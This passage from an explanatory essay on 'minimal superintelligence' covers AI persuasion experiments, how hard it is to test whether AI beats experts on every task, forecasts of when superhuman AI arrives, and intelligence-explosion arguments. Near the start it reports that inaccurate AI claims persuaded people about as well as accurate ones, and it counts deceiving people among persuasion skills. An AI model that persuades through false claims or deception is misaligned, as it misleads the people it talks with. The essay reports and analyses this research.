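The tie may be more informative about whether AI has better judgment about what to say. But under a rule of equal time and equal cost, the AI's speed is a legitimate advantage, so its lead without the limit is the relevant result. The result could also depend on what counts as success. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A test that rewarded only honest persuasion might produce a smaller lead or a different winner.

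Most of the effect on opinions disappeared with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

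It is much less clear that AI is this persuasive outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI now beats expert humans in studies but finds no evidence that it is as persuasive in the real world. He thinks this matters beyond persuasion because it may show whether AI's progress on tasks that are easy to check will carry over to tasks that are harder to check. If it doesn't, AI will probably surpass experts on those harder-to-check tasks last, and it will be hard to tell when it has.

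Lack of influence doesn't imply lack of skill, though, since even a brilliant human debater would have little influence without an audience. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Their typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would spend that long discussing housing policy with a stranger.

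Persuasion also covers much more than text chats. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) includes building relationships, holding the public's attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies. As examples of the best human persuaders, Linch suggests Henry Kissinger in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. None of the experiments tested anyone like that, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested. The evidence strongly suggests that AI leads at persuading strangers in short text conversations, but it doesn't establish whether AI leads at winning elections or negotiating peace.

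### How could anyone show a lead on every task?

Hackenburg and colleagues needed almost 19,000 conversations to study a narrow range of persuasion. Testing 1,000 tasks on that scale would take about 19 million trials, most of them with human experts or members of the public.

Random sampling would reduce the work. If testers drew 1,000 tasks at random from an agreed list and the system beat the best expert on all of them, they could be 95 percent confident that it leads on at least 99.7 percent of the list, since a system that led on fewer would have less than a 5 percent chance of such a run. Raising that figure to 99.97 percent would take about 10,000 wins in a row. No sample could raise it to 100 percent, and testers would learn nothing about tasks missing from the list.

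Another approach is to look for failures. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defines AGI as the point when people can no longer identify ways in which AI is less capable than they are. This takes much less work than testing every task, because people can concentrate on likely weaknesses. But a system could pass because nobody had looked very hard. A long period without failures would be more convincing if there were a large prize for any expert who could still beat the system.

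Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* sets a more formal test for AAI-5, its grade for superintelligence. In every family of tasks, the AI's average lead over groups of experts must be at least, say, twice its standard error (the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks).

Because the test uses averages, it can miss a task on which the AI is worse. Suppose a family has 25 tasks scored from 0 to 1. The AI leads the experts by 0.10 on 24 of them and trails by 0.30 on the other. Its average lead is 0.084, the standard deviation of the leads is 0.08, and the standard error is 0.08 ÷ √25 = 0.016. The average lead is 5.25 times its standard error, far above the required 2. Passing the test would therefore show that the AI leads on average in each family, but not that it leads on every task, as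 minimal superintelligence requires.

The test can also reject a system that really is better. Suppose there are 100 families and the AI's true lead in each is three standard errors. Because of random variation, the AI would have an 84 percent chance of scoring at least 2 in any one family, but only about a 3 in 100 million chance of doing so in all 100. With a true lead of five standard errors, the chance of doing so in all 100 rises to about 87 percent. Larger families would help but would require more testing.

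Repeated testing causes the opposite problem. A system exactly level with the experts in one family has about a 2 percent chance of passing there by luck. If its developers tested 30 slightly different versions and the results were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed. Testers should therefore count every attempt and use new tasks each time.

There is also a theoretical limit to how far reading a system's code can replace this testing. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox calls a property of a program "semantic" if it depends only on what the program outputs for each input. He proves that if some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

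For any program *P*, one can write a new program that first runs *P* and then behaves exactly like a system known to be minimally superintelligent. The new program gives the same answers as that system if *P* eventually stops, and never answers if *P* runs forever. A procedure that could recognize superintelligence from answers alone would therefore reveal whether *P* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

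This changes once speed counts, because *P* might take a century to stop, and the new program would then miss every deadline even though its answers were perfect. Fox argues that intelligence probably depends on speed, since few people would call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to reply. He therefore rejects the conclusion by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no procedure can always tell whether a machine is intelligent. He thinks nobody has proved whether such a procedure exists.

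The limit doesn't apply to a fixed list of tasks with deadlines. If a computer can mark the answers, testers can run the system on each task, stop it when time is up and compare its score with the experts'. Even for semantic properties, the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every possible program. Someone might still prove that a particular system beats a stated score on every problem of a certain kind, for example that it always multiplies correctly. A similar proof for diplomacy or poetry would first require a mathematical definition of success, which nobody has.

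## When the threshold is expected

Two forecasting questions come close to minimal superintelligence, though no standard question matches it exactly. The AI Futures Project asks about top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which must be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The forecasting group Sentinel asks about AI that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". Minimal superintelligence is harder to reach than TED-AI, because "virtually all" allows exceptions, and easier to reach than Sentinel's version, because any margin over the best human is enough. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect it to arrive between the two.

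### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues each estimated the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Their estimates fell between 35 and 65 percent. They all also thought that AI would probably reach an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027.

Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8). Less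 than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
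| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

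The last method uses the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates how AI automates coding, then acquires research taste, and then improves itself up to superintelligence. Nobody knows the right values for many of the model's settings, so each run draws them from a range and produces a different future. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026, and in half of those a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because the remaining runs had a speed-up that grew more slowly than in most of the runs they had first kept.

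Filtering corrects the model's settings but keeps its structure. If the structure is why the model failed to predict the acceleration, the surviving runs could be wrong in the same way. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. Agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on recent data from one company.

None of these dates is for TED-AI itself. The 35 to 65 percent estimate is the authors' overall judgment, which also depends on how quickly automated researchers would then improve AI at everything else. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. If he is right, the forecast for AI research deserves more trust than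 the one for TED-AI.

Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the current speed-up. She still considers the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

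The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

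The expected date also depends on the assumption that nobody slows AI down. A panel surveyed by the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate "pacing" by companies or governments would delay TED-AI by a year or more. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar added the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's dates, which moved the median back by seven to nine months. His calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten, though he suspects that governments would be more likely to act if they had more time.

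### Sentinel's forecast

In the first half of 2026, Sentinel asked its forecasters when AI would become much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming that no catastrophe intervened and that neither governments nor AI companies slowed development. Their five medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, so the middle estimate was 2031. The individual ranges were much wider. One forecaster gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen by October 2027, the earliest such date in the group, and at least one other gave more than a 10 percent chance that it would never happen.

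Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that by November Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI, meaning AI far better than anyone at everything, from 2031 to about 2028. That is close to the AI Futures Project's date for TED-AI, which is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. If both groups are right, the two would arrive close together, with minimal superintelligence in between, around 2028.

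The exact wording may not have mattered much, however. A reader complained that Sentinel's question was too vague and suggested the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence, which specifies how large the lead must be. Depending on the definition, the reader's own median could be a few years to a few centuries away. Sentinel replied that for a regular newsletter it made little sense "to sweat the operationalization much".

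### A panel that expects it two decades later

The Forecasting Research Institute published a very different forecast in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's long-term panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, with the general public for comparison.

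| Forecast | Whom AI must beat | Where | When asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Top experts | Virtually all tasks | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |
| Sentinel, first forecast | The best human, by a lot | Every cognitive task | First half of 2026 | 2031 |
| Sentinel, revised | "Superhuman" AI | Not specified | By November 2026 | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation | April and May 2026 | 2050 |
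| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 90th-percentile professionals | Every mainly non-physical occupation | April and May 2026 | 2047 |

The panel's dates are about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's, even though the panel's milestone demands less skill. A lawyer at the 90th percentile is much easier to beat than the best lawyer alive. The wording explains some of the difference. The panel's milestone is stricter about breadth, because it isn't met if AI still trails in even one occupation, and AI will probably pass the last occupation long after most of the others.

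The conditions in the questions don't explain the gap, because assuming that the milestone arrives this century makes the panel's dates earlier. If a forecaster thinks the milestone has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, their median under that assumption is the year by which their overall probability reaches 40 percent. Their median without the assumption is the year it reaches 50 percent, which would be later.

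The panel also answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic. To see how much that could matter, suppose a superforecaster who said 2047 now believes that AI progress has permanently doubled in speed. The remaining 21 years of progress at the old rate would take ten and a half years, so the new date would be about 2037. That would close roughly half the gap with the AI Futures Project. To close the rest, the superforecaster would have to expect further acceleration, and people disagree about whether that will happen.

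Sentinel's median was 16 years earlier than the superforecasters', even though its question required a bigger lead over more skilled people. The survey date can't explain this gap, because Sentinel made its first forecast at roughly the same time as the panel. Who answered probably explains much of it, since even Sentinel's five forecasters, answering the same question, gave medians that spanned twenty years. The forecaster with the latest median agreed with the panel's experts. People who choose to work on AI forecasting may also be more likely than economists to think that AI will advance quickly, either because they know more about it or because that belief drew them to the subject.

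The cleanest way to settle this would be to ask half of one panel the institute's question and the other half the AI Futures Project's. Any large difference between the two halves' answers would then come from the wording.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

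These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, including one that each participant expected to be among the last to become automatable. This order may have made people think of the hardest cases, whereas "every task" is easy to read as "tasks in general".

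If "every task" has that effect, forecasts for minimal superintelligence could be too early even when the question is worded correctly. A participant who imagines coding, mathematics and report writing may give the date when AI outperforms every expert at those, but the threshold also requires it to do so at wine tasting, labor negotiations and children's poetry.

The surveys' combined dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each participant in the AI Impacts surveys gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and that both steps require judgment. The choice of merging method can shift the result by years, even in a tiny sample. The middle one of Sentinel's five medians is 2031, but their average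 is almost 2036.

Cotra has pointed out that when someone's median forecast is short, changing the definition can double or triple it. For example, a person might expect AI to automate AI research in two years, but to beat every expert at everything in six. The extra four years triple that forecast, though they might make little difference to a forecast of 2050.

Forecasters can also disagree in opposite directions about different milestones. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, one commenter compared medians with Eli Lifland, a member of the project. Their medians were close, but the commenter expected AI to automate coding somewhat sooner than Lifland did and to reach TEDAI somewhat later, so neither was simply more optimistic about AI. The commenter had first described the comparison differently and admitted that these views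 were not very stable.

People can also confuse questions about what AI can do with questions about what people use it for. A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be intelligent enough by 2027 to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. According to a commenter, the forecaster's central scenario had AI doing half of such jobs within ten years of that point. Full offices in 2028 would therefore not show that the forecast about capability was wrong.

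Mowshowitz notes that people who discuss "timelines" may mean the time until AI has a certain ability, until it affects the physical world, or until human decisions no longer make a difference. He writes that they typically use "superintelligence" to mean something like AI that can do approximately everything better than "you". If "you" means an ordinary person, that standard is far lower than minimal superintelligence, which requires AI to outperform every human expert wherever that is possible.

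### The record of past forecasts

For most of the field's history, the best-known forecasts were too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many of them. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The archive also includes Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

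A list that includes only failures can't show how often forecasters fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes, but by September it had settled only five forecasts, chosen from the most publicized predictions. The forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was right. The other four were wrong, including the one closest to the minimal threshold, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

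More recent and more careful forecasts have mostly underestimated progress instead. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that something they promised in six months usually arrived in six to eighteen.

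Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above every group's average, but AI reached 53 percent a year before the deadline. Most forecasters expected AI agents to manage tasks that take people three hours, with 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, and AI had done so by April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

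The same forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. They underestimated AI's abilities much more than the speed of its economic effects. Since the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone concerns ability, these errors are a good reason to expect it earlier than 2047. But the superforecasters had underestimated progress more than the experts did, and they also gave a slightly earlier date for the milestone. Adjusting each group's forecast for its past errors would therefore widen the disagreement between them.

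The AI Futures Project's forecasting record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that, by February 2026, progress on the measures predicted in the project's AI 2027 scenario was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July, a preliminary analysis had raised this to about 75 percent. The scenario therefore overestimated the overall pace of progress, but it underestimated revenue. It gave the leading AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

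The project has also revised its forecasts often. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the team had slightly shorter timelines and felt somewhat more confident in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish author, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the authors thought 2027 was likely.

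Other forecasters have made similar reversals. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trends. It was reasonable to change forecasts after METR's surprising findings. But a group that has moved its dates by years in both directions within twelve months could easily move them again, so 35 to 65 percent is better read as a serious possibility than as a settled estimate.

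Todd's results also can't be applied directly to minimal superintelligence. Several of the largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and AI has improved fastest. The date of minimal superintelligence depends on the tasks where AI improves most slowly, and a forecaster who was far too pessimistic about mathematics might still be too optimistic about those. Todd also thinks many of his own forecasts were too low because he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024. The errors are therefore closer to one big surprise than to a dozen separate ones.

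## Whether the threshold starts a rapid takeoff or is crossed during one

Forecasters who expect minimal superintelligence around 2028 and those who expect it in the 2040s disagree largely about whether AI progress will keep accelerating. The classic argument for acceleration is Good's from 1965, in which a superhuman machine causes the takeoff. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses everyone at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design a better one still, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

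The argument needs only a machine that surpasses people, by however little, so a minimal superintelligence seems to be enough.

However, large companies build the leading AI systems, so the owner of a machine that only beats individual engineers might have to run many copies of it to match the company that made it. The explosion therefore depends on having enough chips from the first step.

### Chalmers's three premises

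The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one far beyond that, perhaps as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

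1. People will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore, AI++ will eventually exist.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war could stop them, as could a decision not to build such systems.

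AI+ closely matches minimal superintelligence, but Chalmers ranks systems on a single scale of intelligence, while minimal superintelligence is defined by comparison with experts on each task. He also doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a system that outperformed every expert only because it worked faster could be minimally superintelligent without being AI+.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine, and that engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040.

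Chalmers's second premise depends on how people build the AI. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, because engineers can make a system more intelligent by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise looks strong.

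The third premise describes the explosion. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the difference in their intelligence. If AI₁ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, enough steps will lead to AI++. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

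The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain that produces a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even over unlimited generations, those gains would compound to only about 21 percent. AI could then cross the minimal threshold and stay just above it.

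Chalmers replies that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system over a limited number of steps, say 100. But the result then depends heavily on the size of δ. A hundred gains of 10 percent multiply intelligence almost 14,000 times, while a hundred gains of a tenth of a percent add only about 10 percent. A minimal superintelligence can exceed the best human by any margin, so reaching that threshold guarantees very little about what the next hundred steps would achieve.

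### Why automated research probably comes first

The argument doesn't require the machine to be better than people at everything. Chalmers restates it without the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that helps a system create successors with more of *G*. If another capacity *H*, such as scientific reasoning, improves along with *G*, both will explode. He also says the process could in principle start below human level, as long as the system can improve itself.

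Minimal superintelligence may not start the takeoff, because a system could do all the work of AI researchers and still lose to people at labor negotiations or at interpreting a cluttered photograph. For this reason, Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research to come before top-human-expert-dominating AI. Minimal superintelligence would probably come even later, because it allows no exceptions. AI would then cross the minimal threshold partway through the takeoff.

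AI will probably overtake the best AI researchers before it overtakes the best diplomats, because AI companies have an unusually strong reason to train their systems for AI research, and computers can check much of the programming involved. The order could be different if AI research turned out to be one of AI's weakest tasks. Research projects last for months, and AI agents were still weak at learning over months in late 2026. If that were the last weakness to disappear, AI might overtake the best researchers and the best diplomats at almost the same time.

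The takeoff could also begin before research is fully automated, since a system that does half the work of a research team can already speed up the team's progress.

### Three years of progress in seven months

Suppose that when AI fully automates AI research, it still trails the best humans at some tasks, and that human researchers would need three more years to fix those weaknesses. If automation makes research five times faster, fixing them would take about seven months (36 months ÷ 5).

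That calculation assumes that only researchers limit progress. They also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which research labor and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, if labor becomes five times faster while the supply of chips stays on its previous trend, methods improve only √5 (about 2.2) times as fast.

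Progress also comes from larger training runs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply about 45 percent of that growth, and only that part speeds up when AI does the research.

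| What limits progress | Overall speed-up | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speed of researchers | 5.0 | 7 months |
| Training runs also grow no faster than before | 2.8 | 13 months |
| Computing for experiments also limits researchers | 2.2 | 16 months |
| Training runs and experiments both limit progress | 1.6 | 23 months |

Even the last row may be optimistic, because in Cotra's model enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. Extra thinking may not shorten some delays. If 40 percent of the three years were spent waiting for training runs that nobody could shorten, the work would still take at least 14 months, however fast the researchers thought.

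But the speed-up may grow as the AI improves. Suppose research starts at twice the human pace, and the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress. The three years would then take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 10.5 months in total. Chalmers quotes a similar calculation that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on toward infinity. Chalmers notes that physical laws would stop the process somewhere, though probably far above human level.

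Faster AI research might do little to help AI master the last few tasks. Suppose AI can learn to run chemical plants as well as the best engineers only by observing real plants for two years. If AI research became automatic at the start of those two years and ran at five times the human pace, AI would make ten years of normal progress on most other tasks by the end of them. Only then would it master chemical plants and cross the minimal threshold.

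### Whether acceleration sustains itself

Automating research speeds up progress at least temporarily. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on whether each improvement speeds up research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, is below 1. Fermi's team reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. It grew that slowly only because some neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

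Yudkowsky's uranium example shows that the time each cycle takes can matter as much as the gain it produces, though he doesn't argue that AI must behave like uranium. An AI that improves itself by rewriting its software could start another cycle at once, while one that needs better chips might have to wait for someone to build a factory.

Models of AI progress use a similar number, *r*, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes as

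*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, but the next doubling requires more research than the last. In the simplest model, which ignores the computing that experiments need, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

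| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 256 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. If *r* is well below 1, automating research gives a burst of progress that soon slows down, and the minimal threshold could still be many years away. If *r* is well above 1, AI could go from automated research to minimal superintelligence in months and then keep improving.

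Measuring *r* is difficult because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small run and fourfold in a run a hundred thousand times larger. If a company discovers such a technique and then buys many more chips, its records will show the gains as algorithmic, even though they required the extra chips. During an explosion driven by software alone, there would be few extra chips, so the same discovery would improve efficiency less.

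Davidson thinks this error is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for training runs to grow between measurements. In another invented example, a company measures a threefold gain from a year of better algorithms, but would have measured a 2.5-fold gain with training runs of a fixed size. Correcting for this lowers *r* by about 17 percent. An estimate of 1.5 would fall to 1.25 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.1 would fall to about 0.9 and imply a fizzle. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to make this correction.

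### Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic

The most striking public sign of acceleration is a faster fall in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

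The recent fall in pretraining loss doesn't mean that AI started improving seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later training. The recent fall in loss looks steeper because it follows this flat stretch.

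The loss data also don't show that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had. This explanation fits the timing well. If it is right, the decline in loss should slow once the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is driving the improvement, the fast decline should continue or speed up.

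Some of the change could also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test material was limited. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several weaknesses that OpenAI's post acknowledges, including that nobody knows how low loss can go. There is also no known way to convert a loss into a date when AI will outperform the best negotiator.

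Anthropic's acceleration is more relevant to the feedback loop because METR tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra argues that such a doubling implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Since larger training runs supply part of the progress, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Under her model, that requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast. She raises her rough estimate to ten times because the easiest ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up.

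Anthropic's staff guessed about twelve. In an earlier, lower estimate listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa concluded in July that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. The two estimates don't conflict, since Kwa's is only a lower bound and covers only part of what AI does. But if Cotra's is right, limited computing power and harder problems are already canceling out most of the benefit, since a tenfold gain in labor only doubles progress.

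The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another explanation for the doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. On a public index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's speedup came in late 2025, perhaps for the same reason as OpenAI's. Each company sped up once and then improved at a steady rate, which looks more like a single gain from a new training method than the start of an explosion.

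METR's conclusion that AI now accounts for most of the faster pace is evidence against this, but outsiders can't see METR's main reasons, and METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. A steady pace wouldn't settle the matter either, because if ideas are getting harder to find, Anthropic would need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at twice its old speed. The clearest sign of a self-sustaining takeoff would be another large speed-up that neither a matching increase in computing power nor a new training method could explain.

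### The case for a slow passage

Steve Newman's *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that AI will stay just above the human level for "years (if not decades)". The essay starts from a model in which small differences in skill compound. A weak programmer might make a plan with twice as many steps as necessary and take twice as long over each step, so the project takes four times as long. The effect can be much greater in large projects, which have many layers of planning.

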